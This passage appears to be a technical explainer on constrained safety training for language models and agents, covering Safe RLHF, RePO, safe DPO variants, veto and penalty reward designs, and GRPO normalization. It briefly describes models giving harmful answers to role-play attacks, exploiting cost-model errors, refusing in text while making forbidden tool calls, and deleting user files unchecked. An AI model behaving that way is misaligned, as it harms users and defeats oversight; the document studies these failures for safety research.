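Before the update, training slightly reinforces the harmful answer because it is so useful, but afterwards training discourages it. If the average cost later falls to −5, which is 2 below the limit, the same rule brings λ back down to 1.11.

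The step size depends on the multiplier λ. A violation of 5 raises λ by 22% when λ = 1, but by only 2% when λ = 0.1. A run whose multiplier is small after a long safe stretch will therefore react slowly when harm returns.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. It had little safety training, and about half of its answers to their test prompts were harmful. They ran the procedure three times, producing Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round, they collected new responses and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy.

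Before the second and third rounds, researchers also tried to draw harmful answers from the latest model and added the prompts that worked to the training prompts. Some of these prompts used role-play, and others asked for the advantages of something harmful. In another kind of failure, the model refused and gave harmful information in the same answer. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 declined to answer but then compared knives and guns.

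Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. The researchers also computed Elo ratings from human judges' pairwise comparisons of the models' answers. Beaver-v3 scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, judges would prefer Beaver-v3's answer about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the differences were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

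These are large improvements on both counts, and the most important of them is based on human labels. But the researchers built the evaluation set themselves and included a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks, so it resembled the training data. The three rounds also added a lot of new data, and the overall improvement doesn't show how much came from that data and how much from the constraint. The method also doesn't guarantee that a trained model meets its limit, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out.

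### Seven fixed weights

To test the adaptive multiplier, Dai and colleagues also trained models with a fixed additive penalty, using the reward R − νC with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with Alpaca-7B's, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The two lowest and three highest weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

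This is reasonable evidence that an adaptive multiplier saves some searching, but weaker evidence that a changing penalty beats every constant one. If the multiplier settles, a fixed weight at that value should in principle lead to the same model because of the KL penalty. The seven weights may have missed that value, since they leave wide gaps between 0.5 and 1 and between 2 and 5. Fixing ν at the value that λ settled on in the Safe RLHF run would have been more informative.

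The two methods may also have scaled their rewards differently. The fixed-weight reward, as the paper writes it, is not divided by 1 + ν. At ν = 100, the KL penalty would then be tiny compared with the cost term, so the fixed-weight model could drift much further from its starting point than a Safe RLHF model with a large λ.

Evaluations by GPT-4 and by human workers both showed large gains from Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3, but the gain in helpfulness was about a third smaller in GPT-4's evaluation. Win rates against Alpaca-7B also don't show whether each model met the cost limit, which the adaptive multiplier is supposed to ensure.

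### When safe answers pay for unsafe ones

A limit on average cost lets harmless responses offset harmful ones, and a learned cost makes this worse. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call the problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model answers two prompts with costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe.

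If the cost were 0 for a harmless response and 1 for a harmful one, the average would be 0.5, and nobody would mistake the model for a safe one. The learned cost causes trouble because its scale is closer to a measure of confidence that a response is harmful than of the damage it would do. If σ(C) is the probability of a harmful label, a cost of −3 means 95% confidence that a response is harmless, and −10 means 99.995%. The extra confidence makes almost no practical difference, but it lowers the average cost enough to offset a response that is almost certainly harmful.

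Their method, rectified policy optimization (RePO), replaces C with max(C, 0). Every safe response then has zero cost, however safe it is, so it can't offset an unsafe one, and the average reaches zero only if every response is safe. Slater's condition fails for this problem because no policy can have a rectified cost below zero. RePO therefore raises λ by an amount proportional to the average rectified cost until λ reaches a cap, instead of searching for an optimal multiplier, and never lowers it.

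RePO splits each batch into safe and unsafe responses. It updates the policy on the safe ones using reward alone, and on the unsafe ones using the same combination of reward and cost as Safe RLHF, including the division by 1 + λ. It doesn't apply the rectification directly to the advantages because a response can have a below-average cost and still be unsafe.

Peng and colleagues tested for compensation by choosing prompts on which Alpaca-7B already met the average limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. The limit therefore didn't require safer responses, and training with it didn't improve safety. By the end of training, about a third of the 128 responses in each batch were still unsafe, compared with only a few under RePO. The result held over five repetitions.

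They also compared finished models. SACPO, the third method in the table, trains for helpfulness and then for safety on stored pairs of responses.

| Model | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | n/a | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF (Beaver-v1) | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
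| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |

The Safe RLHF model's average cost is far below a limit of zero, but more than 9% of its responses are unsafe. On the smaller Llama 3.2-3B, Safe RLHF reached an average cost of −6.92, with 23% of responses unsafe. These tests used the same cost model for training and scoring, which favours any method that learned to exploit the cost model's mistakes. Evaluation with GPT-4, mostly on different prompts, also ranked RePO first but reversed the order of the other two methods.

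Peng and colleagues attribute RePO's lead over Safe RLHF to the rectification, but something else must be contributing. Every policy that keeps each response safe also satisfies the average limit, so, ignoring the KL penalty, the best policy under the average limit must earn at least as much reward as the best one under the per-response limit. But RePO's model has both a higher reward and a lower average cost than the Safe RLHF model, so the Safe RLHF model can't be close to the best solution of its own problem. On Llama 3.2-3B, the two methods also used different settings, including a policy learning rate two and a half times higher for RePO. The comparison on Alpaca-7B used Beaver-v1, the first of the three Beaver models. Beaver-v3, trained with an average limit and a threshold of −3, had a harm rate of 2.45% by human labels.

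RePO's multiplier also has a weakness, because any response with a positive cost raises λ permanently, even if the cost model got it wrong. Since a language model will always produce a few such responses, λ keeps climbing towards its cap, which was 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama 3.2-3B. If a run reaches the cap, the rest of training uses a fixed penalty that the trainer chose in advance. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) rectifies the average cost instead, arguing that limits on each response make training brittle.

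Harmless answers on one topic can also offset harmful answers on another. *Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained with one overall safety score can look safe on average while remaining relatively unsafe in a few categories of harm. The paper's method gives each category its own adaptive safety margin.

### Training without the reinforcement-learning loop

Safe RLHF is expensive, since it has to generate new responses at every step and score each one with two other large models. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, learns from stored pairs of responses instead. For a reward r and a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy is known to be

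π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β),

where π_ref is the starting model. Read backwards, the formula gives the reward of a response, up to a constant for each prompt, from how much more likely the trained policy makes it than the starting model did. The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. DPO can therefore put the policy itself into the pairwise loss, in place of a reward model.

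*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) replaces the reward r with r − λc, where c is the cost. The method relabels the stored pairs using this combined score, runs DPO on them, measures the resulting model's average cost and adjusts λ. It doesn't use PPO, but it still needs trained reward and cost models to relabel the pairs, and in principle each new λ requires another DPO run.

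With λ = 0.4, Liu, Zheng and Sun's model had an average reward of 4.26 and an average cost of −0.58, just inside the limit of zero. Beaver-v1 scored 0.39 and −11.64 on the same test. The two models started from different base models, so the difference in reward isn't a fair measure of the methods. The λ = 0.4 model's costs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16.7. If they followed a bell curve, about 49% of its responses would have a cost above zero. Liu, Zheng and Sun note that their objective focuses more on expected cost than on variance.

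Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, go back to the limit on every response. They give unsafe responses a reward of minus infinity, which by the formula above gives them a probability of zero. In a stored pair, a safe response must then always beat an unsafe one. This needs neither a reward model nor a cost model, only the existing preferences and safety labels:

- If the preferred response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
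- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both are unsafe, the pair is discarded.

In the serial-killer example, the pair swaps and the refusal becomes the winner. Ordinary DPO then runs on the edited data.

The method also has an optional margin Δ, which requires a larger gap between safe and unsafe responses. Kim and colleagues prove that Δ doesn't change the optimal policy, because the optimal gap is already infinite and a finite margin adds nothing to it. Training never reaches an infinite gap, however, so Δ does affect the trained model. *BSO* (2026) calls Δ a heuristic because the original objective doesn't imply it.

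In tests on about 3,000 held-out entries from the Safe RLHF data, the SafeDPO models were close to 100% safe. Kim and colleagues acknowledge on their conference poster that this strictness makes the models more conservative. Discarding pairs also limits what the model can learn. If the starting model almost always answers some kind of prompt harmfully, most pairs for that kind of prompt contain two unsafe responses and are discarded, so the model learns little from the cases it handles worst.

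Separate reward and cost models remain in use. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) uses them only to choose the preference pairs for DPO, before training begins. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and weighs reward against cost while the model generates text.

### From one reply to a long trajectory

Dai and colleagues list the restriction to single-turn conversation as a limitation and suggest extending the method to several turns. For an agent with tools, the equations would need little change, since the cost of a response becomes the cost of a trajectory, but the labels and the cost model would have to change much more.

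The released cost models were trained on the 14 categories of harm, none of which covers accidentally deleting a user's own files. In chat, the prompt and the answer usually contain everything a labeller needs. An agent can do harm that its final message doesn't mention, and *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) notes that a model may refuse in text but still make the forbidden tool call. A sequence of calls may also be harmful even if each call looks acceptable on its own. Labellers would therefore have to read an agent's whole trajectory, including tool outputs.

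Even that may not be enough. In the first disk-space example, two rollouts deleted a folder without looking, and only one of them destroyed photos. Their transcripts were identical, so neither a labeller nor a cost model could tell them apart. If such folders matter 10% of the time, the best prediction for both rollouts is a 10% probability of harm, which corresponds to a cost of ln(0.1 / 0.9), or about −2.2. Deleting without looking would then count as safe under a limit of zero, and RePO would not penalize it.

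The boundary at a cost of zero corresponds to a 50% chance of harm. That is reasonable when a labeller can see whether an answer is harmful, but far too lenient for irreversible actions with hidden consequences. To set the boundary at a 1% chance of harm, a trainer would have to move it to a cost of about −4.6. A program that inspects the disk afterwards avoids the problem, because it can give the two deletions different costs.

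Safe RLHF is also harder to apply to long trajectories. Its critics propagate one reward and one cost back through at most 512 tokens. An agent's trajectory may contain dozens of tool calls and many thousands of tokens, and the harm may come from one short command near the start. The KL penalty applies to every token, so its total grows with length while the final reward and cost scores don't. A penalty weight that suited short answers could therefore keep a long-running agent too close to its starting model.

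Labels for each step would help, but Agarwal and colleagues note that agent tasks usually lack a known correct action at each step, so they score complete trajectories. *RUBAS* (2026) also scores complete trajectories, but it gives separate scores for the choice of tools, the arguments passed to them, the final response and helpfulness. On the disk-space request, separate scores could distinguish an agent that correctly chose the delete command but gave it the wrong folder from one that should not have deleted anything.

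## Choosing between a veto, a fixed penalty and an adaptive price

The training algorithm can only raise one score, so the trainer has to combine the measures of a trajectory's usefulness and harm into a single number. In the simplest case, the agent either does the task or fails, and either causes harm or doesn't. That leaves four outcomes, and a rule for combining usefulness and harm assigns a score to each.

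### Scoring the four outcomes

| Outcome | Zero veto | Negative veto | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safe failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe success | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Unsafe failure | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −2 |

The zero veto withholds the task reward after any harm, and the negative veto replaces it with −1. The last two columns are additive penalties. Safe success comes first under every rule, but the order of the rest differs:

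- Zero veto: the other three outcomes tie.
- Negative veto: safe failure comes second, and the two unsafe outcomes tie for last.
- Penalty of 0.5: unsafe success, then safe failure, then unsafe failure.
- Penalty of 2: safe failure, then unsafe success, then unsafe failure.

If success earns a reward of 1 and unsafe behavior incurs a fixed penalty p, an unsafe success scores 1 − p and a safe failure scores 0. The unsafe success therefore scores higher whenever p is less than 1. With a penalty of 0.5, the disk-space agent scores 0.5 if it frees the space but destroys the only copy of someone's photos, and 0 if it looks at the folders, cannot tell what is junk, and stops.

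An adaptive price can start at 0.5 and end at 2, and the order of these two outcomes flips when it passes 1.

A veto is also a penalty, but its size depends on whether the task succeeded. The zero veto subtracts 1 from the reward after a success and nothing after a failure, so an agent loses nothing by causing harm on a task it would fail anyway. The negative veto subtracts 2 after a success and 1 after a failure.

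### From outcomes to behaviour

The agent chooses a route, not an outcome, and each route leads to several outcomes with different probabilities. Take the three routes from the disk-space example again. Deleting directly always frees the space and does harm 10% of the time. Checking first frees the space 90% of the time and does harm 1% of the time (assume that these harmful runs are among the successful ones). The average scores are:

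| Route | Zero veto | Negative veto | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete directly | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Check first | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.895 | 0.88 |
| Decline | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Under the zero veto, deleting directly earns a slightly higher average reward than checking. Checking fails one time in ten, and a harmless failure earns zero, the same as a run that loses a photo collection. Checking has the higher average under both the negative veto and the penalty of 2. These two rules give identical averages because no run in this example is both harmful and unsuccessful.

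A small penalty can be enough if the safe option works nearly as well as the unsafe one. Suppose checking succeeded 98% of the time instead of 90%. Switching from deleting to checking would then lower reward by 0.02 and harm by 0.09, so any penalty above 0.02 / 0.09, or about 0.22, would make the agent check. A penalty of 0.5 would therefore work, even though an unsafe success would still score higher than a safe failure. That ranking matters most when the agent has no good safe route and should decline.

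On such requests the rules differ sharply. Suppose the agent can only delete or decline, and deleting always frees the space but does harm with probability h. Under the zero veto, deleting scores 1 − h, which beats declining unless harm is certain. With a penalty of 0.5, the agent deletes even if harm is certain. The negative veto and the penalty of 2 make it decline once h passes 50%. For a veto that assigns a score of −v, the break-even risk is 1 / (1 + v), so a trainer who wants the agent to decline at a 1% risk has to set the bad score at −99. (Under group normalization, very large penalties soon stop changing the advantages.)

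Under a fixed rule, such as a veto or a fixed penalty, the amount of harm depends on the requests the agent receives, whereas an adaptive price is adjusted to keep harm near a chosen limit.

### Groups without a safe success

Under GRPO, a rule can provide a training signal only when it gives different scores to rollouts in the same group. The table shows each score minus the group's mean for a group with one safe failure, two unsafe successes and one unsafe failure. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation would change their sizes but not their signs.

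| Rollout | Zero veto | Negative veto | Penalty of 0.5 | Penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe failure | 0 | +0.75 | −0.125 | +1 |
| Unsafe success (two rollouts) | 0 | −0.25 | +0.375 | 0 |
| Unsafe failure | 0 | −0.25 | −0.625 | −1 |

The zero veto provides no learning signal here or in any other group without a safe success. Such groups are common early in training. If 5% of rollouts are safe successes, a group of eight contains none about 66% of the time, and a group of 32 contains none about 19% of the time.

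The negative veto does give a signal, but it reinforces only the safe failure. If that failure was a refusal, the agent learns to refuse. The penalty of 0.5 reinforces the two unsafe successes and discourages the safe failure.

When every rollout in a group is unsafe, both vetoes give equal scores, so the group contributes nothing to the update. An additive penalty also has no effect, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves only the differences in task reward. With two unsafe successes and two unsafe failures, the successes get +0.5 and the failures −0.5 whether the penalty is 0.5, 2 or 200. On requests where the current policy always does harm, an additive penalty therefore trains the agent to complete the task while doing harm, and raising an adaptive price doesn't help. A penalty that increases with the amount of harm can separate such rollouts, unless they all caused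 the same amount.

### Reward designs in agent-safety papers

Papers on agent safety have used several versions of these rules, usually alongside new training data or attack methods. Most papers don't vary the rule while holding the rest fixed, so their overall results can't show which rule is better.

*SaFeR-ToolKit* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a soft veto. If a judge's safety score for a response falls below a threshold, the main part of the reward is only 0.2 times that score, so training can still favour the less unsafe responses in a group where all are unsafe. The model reads images and text, and its "tools" are steps of written reasoning rather than commands that act on anything.

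*Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate pass/fail rule for each type of threat. The agent must carry out ordinary requests without asking for confirmation, refuse malicious ones, and ask the user before sensitive actions such as deleting a cache directory. Every failure scores 0, as under a zero veto, but the score depends on whether the agent followed the procedure rather than on the damage, so deleting the directory without asking scores 0 even if it contained nothing important.

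*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety score of +1 or −1 to a utility score of +1 or −1. A safe success therefore scores 2, an unsafe failure scores −2, and a safe failure and an unsafe success both score 0. This has the same effect as an additive penalty equal to the task reward. For an entirely harmful request, a safe refusal counts as useful and so scores 2.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) train agents to avoid tools with more authority than a task needs. They give the highest score to success with a low-privilege tool and the largest penalty to escalating without trying one. Escalation is acceptable only after the agent has tried several low-privilege tools. A failed run can earn partial credit for trying them, which distinguishes an honest attempt from giving up at once. The four-outcome table does not make this distinction.

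*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses different rewards for different datasets. On ordinary questions, a search agent earns a reward for a correct answer, with no safety term. On harmful questions, an unsafe answer scores −1.5 and a safe one scores between 1 and 4, depending on how much legitimate help it gives. A small extra term rewards safe search queries and penalizes unsafe ones.

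This paper does test parts of its safety reward separately. Using a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, the researchers removed the grading by helpfulness in one test, so that every safe answer scored 4, and the query term in another. The table gives results for one of their three sets of harmful questions, with helpfulness measured from 1 to 4 on the safe answers only.

| Safety reward | Harmful answers | Helpfulness of safe answers | Runs that used search |
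|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 2.2% | 2.69 | 21.8% |
| Without the query term | 8.9% | 2.42 | 41.9% |
| Without grading by helpfulness | 2.6% | 1.81 | 31.9% |
| Without either | 3.0% | 1.84 | 15.3% |

Grading the safe answers made them much more helpful, with almost no loss of safety on this set. When all safe answers get the same score, a bare refusal scores as well as a careful answer, and Zhan and colleagues attribute the low helpfulness to hard refusals. A veto sets the score for unsafe runs, but the trainer also has to decide how to score safe runs relative to each other.

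The query term had less consistent effects. With graded helpfulness, it reduced harmful answers on all three sets. With a flat safety score, it raised them on two of them, from 0.2% to 1.6% and from 0.3% to 1.9%. All these tests measured harmful text, not damage done by a tool.

### Ten rules for staying within a budget

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) compared vetoes, penalties and adaptive prices more broadly in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, training agents with ten different rules in a shared pipeline. The constrained quantity is the amount of some resource that the agent uses, and a violation means using more than a stated budget.

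The trained agents are Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Most of the experiments use AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent carries out everyday requests by writing Python code that calls simulated apps. The budget in AppWorld limits tokens, tool calls or steps, where a step is one turn of the agent and may contain several tool calls. The rest use BabyAI, a small grid world described in text, with a budget of turns.

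The prompt states the total budget, and after every turn the agent sees how much remains. Training uses six budgets for each model and resource. For the 9B model with step limits, the budgets range from 10 to 29 steps. Each group contains eight rollouts of one task under one budget. The update subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

In the table of rules below, R is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise, and c is its spending divided by the budget. When the agent is over budget, u is 1 and e is the excess, c − 1. Otherwise both are 0. σ is the function in Safe RLHF's losses. Λ is an adaptive price with a separate value for each budget, set here to its highest permitted value. The middle columns give the score of a run that spent 50% more than its budget.

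| Rule | Score | Success, 50% over | Failure, 50% over | Mean regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | R − Λu − 0.5 · min(e, 1) | 0.25 | −0.75 | 2.92 |
| Gate | R(1 − u) | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | R − min(c/2, 1) | 0.25 | −0.75 | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | R + 1 − 2σ(2e) | 0.54 | −0.46 | 3.82 |
| Sigmoid | R − σ(2(c − 1)) | 0.27 | −0.73 | 4.31 |
| Exp-Mag | R · exp(−2e) | 0.37 | 0 | 4.32 |
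| Gate-Neg | R(1 − u) − u | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Rate | R − Λu | 0 | −1 | 7.46 |
| Trunc | R, with the run stopped at the limit | n/a | n/a | 7.56 |
| Linear-Mag | R − 0.5 · min(e, 1) | 0.75 | −0.25 | 14.01 |

Gate is the zero veto, and Gate-Neg is the negative veto. Rate puts a plain adaptive price on the event of exceeding the limit. Trunc prevents any training run from exceeding it.

The smooth penalties depend on how much of its budget the agent uses. Linear-Mag grows linearly from the limit to twice the limit, and Dual adds this penalty to an adaptive price. Sigmoid-Gate also starts at the limit but levels off gradually, and Exp-Mag shrinks the reward for a success as the excess grows. Linear-Cost and Sigmoid penalize usage even below the limit, so shorter runs score higher even among those within budget.

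Some of these rules come from the training of large models. Lamb and colleagues take Gate-Neg from Kimi K3 and Linear-Cost from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

### Which rules worked

The main measure is the share of tasks the agent completes within budget. A rule's regret is how far its share falls below that of the best rule at the same budget. For example, if the best rule completes 60% of tasks at a given budget and another completes 55%, the second rule's regret at that budget is 5 points. The table averages regret over budgets and then over eight settings, which pair each of the two models with BabyAI and with each of the three AppWorld resources.

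Dual had the lowest mean regret, 2.92 points, followed by Gate with 3.33, Gate-Neg with 6.00 and Rate with 7.46. Lamb and colleagues call Gate surprisingly competitive for such a simple rule. However, Gate's reward is based on exactly what regret measures, because a run scores zero unless it succeeds within budget. Gate-Neg also trains the agent to distinguish between failing within budget and going over budget, a difference that doesn't affect regret.

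Gate-Neg generally had the highest compliance, the share of runs that finish within budget when no cutoff is enforced. This included harder AppWorld tasks and ASTRA, a set of personal-assistant tasks not used in training. The researchers suggest that the strong penalty makes the agent hesitate near the limit and give up some tasks it could have finished.

Gate-Neg's performance also varies across budgets more than its average suggests. It was the best rule at 16.1% of budgets, second only to Sigmoid-Gate at 20.1%, but it came within two points of the best rule at only 26.0% of budgets, compared with 39.8% for Gate. A trainer who considers a violation, such as deleting files, much worse than an unfinished task might still accept 6 points of regret in exchange for fewer violations.

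Dual combines two rules that did poorly on their own, Rate (7.46 points) and Linear-Mag (14.01). This is partly explained by which rollouts each rule can distinguish within a group. Suppose the budget is 10 steps and four rollouts all fail after 12, 15, 20 and 25 steps. Rate gives each the same penalty, so their advantages are all zero. Linear-Mag gives penalties of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5, which reinforces the shorter runs. In a group where some runs stay within budget, Rate separates them from the others by its full penalty. Linear-Mag barely separates a run just inside the limit from one just outside it, and since its penalty never exceeds 0.5, even a success at three times the budget scores above a failure within budget.

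This can't be the whole explanation, because Gate also gives the four failed rollouts equal scores and still did nearly as well as Dual. Rate's result may also be weak because its price starts at zero. Until the price rises, Rate rewards an over-budget success almost as much as one within budget, whereas Gate never rewards an over-budget success.

The small differences near the top of the table are weak grounds for choosing a rule, because most results come from one training run per rule and setting. Three runs of Linear-Mag with different random seeds differed by about ten points at intermediate budgets, and three of Sigmoid-Gate by a few points. Sigmoid-Gate generally remained ahead of Linear-Mag, so a gap of ten points in mean regret probably reflects a real difference, but the 0.41-point gap between Dual and Gate could easily be chance.

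Most of the rules worked better than having no budget rule. Before training, the 9B model completed only 37% of AppWorld tasks within 36 steps and the 4B model 19%, although both could read their remaining budget. Training on task success alone raised these rates, but budget compliance stayed weak. Agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual learned to make more tool calls per step when they had fewer steps, about 1.9 with a budget of 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32.

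### Letting rollouts run past the limit

Gate and Trunc both score a run 1 if it succeeds within budget and 0 otherwise. Trunc stops a run at the limit, while Gate lets it continue and includes the later tokens in the update. If another run in the group succeeded within budget, those later tokens get a negative advantage, which directly trains the agent not to continue past the limit. Trunc can't provide this signal because it has no later tokens to train on. Gate's mean regret was 3.33 points, compared with 7.56 for Trunc, but Trunc takes less compute because it generates fewer tokens.

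Every training run complies by construction under Trunc, so compliance during training doesn't show whether the agent has learned to comply. A safety filter that blocks every harmful command during training would have the same problem, because the agent could keep proposing harmful commands and look safe until someone removes the filter. Letting the commands run requires a sandbox where they can't do real damage. An alternative that avoids this requirement is to block the command but still penalize the attempt, as *AgentBoundary* does when it counts a proposed side effect as harm.

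Under a veto, an agent that has deleted one important folder gets the same score whether it stops or deletes ten more. One argument against vetoes is therefore that they give the agent no reason to limit the damage after the first violation. The budget experiments offer some evidence against this. Among runs that exceeded the budget, those trained with Gate and Gate-Neg generally did so by comparatively little, though neither rule penalizes the size of the excess.

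A veto may not limit harm as well as it limits overspending. Under Gate, an agent earns nothing if it spends past the limit, so one that has learned to finish early will usually be close to finishing when it runs over. An agent that deletes the wrong folder because it misunderstood the request has no similar reason to stop after one. SafeTask vetoes catastrophes but also penalizes each corrupted item separately, which gives the agent a reason to limit smaller kinds of damage.

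### What the cap on the price does

Rate and Dual start from a constrained problem: complete as many tasks as possible while going over each budget in at most 5% of runs. Each budget has its own limit, so an agent can't make up for overspending on tight budgets by staying well within generous ones. After each batch, the price for a budget changes according to

Λ_new = Λ + s · (p − 0.05), kept between 0 and a cap,

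where p is the share of that budget's runs in the batch that went over. The step size s is 0.06 for the 9B model and 0.24 for the 4B model. If 55% of the 9B model's runs go over, the price rises by 0.03.

Because the target is so low, the price can rise much faster than it can fall. With the 9B model, a batch in which every run goes over raises the price by 0.057, while a batch in which none does lowers it by only 0.003. Falling from 0.5 to zero would take 167 such batches, but the whole training run has only 120 updates, so a price that reaches 0.5 can't get back to zero before training ends.

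The cap is 1 for Rate and 0.5 for Dual, whose other term can subtract a further 0.5. Lamb and colleagues chose these as the largest values at which a success over budget never scores below a failure within budget. They cap the stored multiplier, not just the penalty in the reward, so the penalty can start falling as soon as overspending drops below 5%. If they capped only the penalty, the multiplier could climb far above the cap, and the penalty would not start falling until the multiplier fell back to the cap.

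If the price is capped, training no longer strictly enforces the constraint. If the agent still goes over budget in 20% of runs when the price reaches the cap, the price stays there and acts as a fixed penalty. The researchers therefore do not claim that the trained agents meet the 5% limit, and they say that a strict budget still needs a hard cut-off when the agent is in use.

For harm, a cap on the price equal to the value of the task would usually be too low. With that cap, an unsafe success always scores at least as high as a safe failure, but an agent that might delete somebody's photos should score higher for failing safely. In the disk-space example, the agent starts checking only when the price exceeds 1.11, so with a cap of 1 it would keep deleting without checking however long training continued. A cap for a safety cost must be high enough to allow the price needed to meet the limit.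 The bound from Slater's condition, about 19 for that example at a threshold of 0.05, is a starting point.

If the trainer wants every unsafe success to score below a safe failure, the price also needs a floor above 1. But the price can then no longer fall to the level that just meets the limit, so the agent may be more cautious than the limit requires.

### How far budgets resemble harm

The arithmetic of groups, vetoes and caps applies to any cost, but the rankings come from a cost that is unusually easy to learn from. The agent can read its remaining budget after every turn, and its own actions determine what it spends. The disk-space agent has no comparable measure of risk, and the same deletion may be harmless in one run and disastrous in another. Overspending is also common early in training, so most groups contain examples of it, while only about one in eight SafeTask episodes contains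 a hazard.

The experiments also cover only two models from one family, simulated environments, and agents that each handle a single resource. The result may depend on the training pipeline too, which drops groups in which every advantage is zero and limits pieces of rollouts with negative advantages to a quarter of each batch. This limit weakens the effect of bad scores relative to good ones, so rules that work mainly by punishing violations might do better or worse without it.

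## Setting the size of a penalty under group normalization

If an agent trained with an additive penalty still causes harm, raising the penalty can have almost no effect under GRPO, because the algorithm divides every score by the standard deviation of its group. A larger penalty spreads the scores further apart, so the standard deviation grows with the penalty and cancels the increase.

### How the penalty cancels

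Take a group of G rollouts in which one violator scores g less than the others, which all earn the same reward. The mean is g/G below the common reward. The violator is therefore g(G − 1)/G below the mean, and each of the others is g/G above it. Averaging the squared deviations gives a variance of g²(G − 1)/G², so the standard deviation is g√(G − 1)/G. After the division, the advantages are

−√(G − 1) for the violator and +1/√(G − 1) for each of the others.

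The violator's advantage does not depend on the gap g. It is −1.73 in a group of four, −2.65 in a group of eight and −5.57 in a group of 32, whether the penalty is 0.01 or 1,000. Dong and colleagues show that with k violators in a group of G, each violator's advantage approaches −√((G − k)/k) as the penalty grows. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards.

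Harmless rollouts usually differ slightly in score too. In the next group, five rollouts deleted without checking and scored 1.0, two checked first and scored 0.9, and one destroyed something and scored −P.

| Rollout | Score | P = 1 | P = 8 | P = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted directly, no harm (five) | 1.0 | +0.42 | +0.39 | +0.38 |
| Checked first (two) | 0.9 | +0.27 | +0.35 | +0.38 |
| Violation (one) | −P | −2.64 | −2.65 | −2.65 |

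Making the penalty eight times larger changes the violator's advantage by less than 0.01. It also narrows the gap between direct and checked rollouts, but no penalty can reverse their order, because dividing by a positive number preserves it.

The penalty stops mattering surprisingly early. If the harmless rollouts have a standard deviation of s and the violator scores g below their average, its advantage is

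−√(G − 1) · g / √(g² + G s²).

The negative advantage reaches 95% of its limit when the gap g is about 3√G times s. Here s is 0.045, so a gap of 0.38 is enough. A violation that still scores about 0.6 therefore gets nearly the largest negative advantage possible.

### Groups in which nothing goes wrong

Now suppose no rollout did any harm. Six deleted directly and scored 1.0, and two checked first and scored 0.9. The mean is 0.975 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so the direct rollouts get +0.58 and the checked ones get −1.73. The penalty does not affect this group, yet training pushes against checking more than six times as hard as it pushed for checking in the group with a violation at P = 1. The push would be just as strong if checking lowered the score by 0.001 instead of 0.1.

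Whether the update favors checking depends on how often groups contain a violation. Suppose the agent deletes directly in 75% of its rollouts, and direct deletion does harm 10% of the time. About 54% of groups of eight then contain no violation, and in those groups the advantages of the checked rollouts add up to −3.15 on average. In the other 46% they add up to at most +0.77, even with an infinite penalty. The average over all groups is about −1.33 per group, so checking becomes rarer, even though with P = 8 its average reward is 0.9, compared with only 0.1 for deleting directly.

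Larger groups help. With 32 rollouts, only 8% of groups contain no violation, and the same calculation at P = 8 favours checking.

The division also amplifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in a prompt's normalized update is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards, so prompts whose rollouts all score about the same give the noisiest updates.

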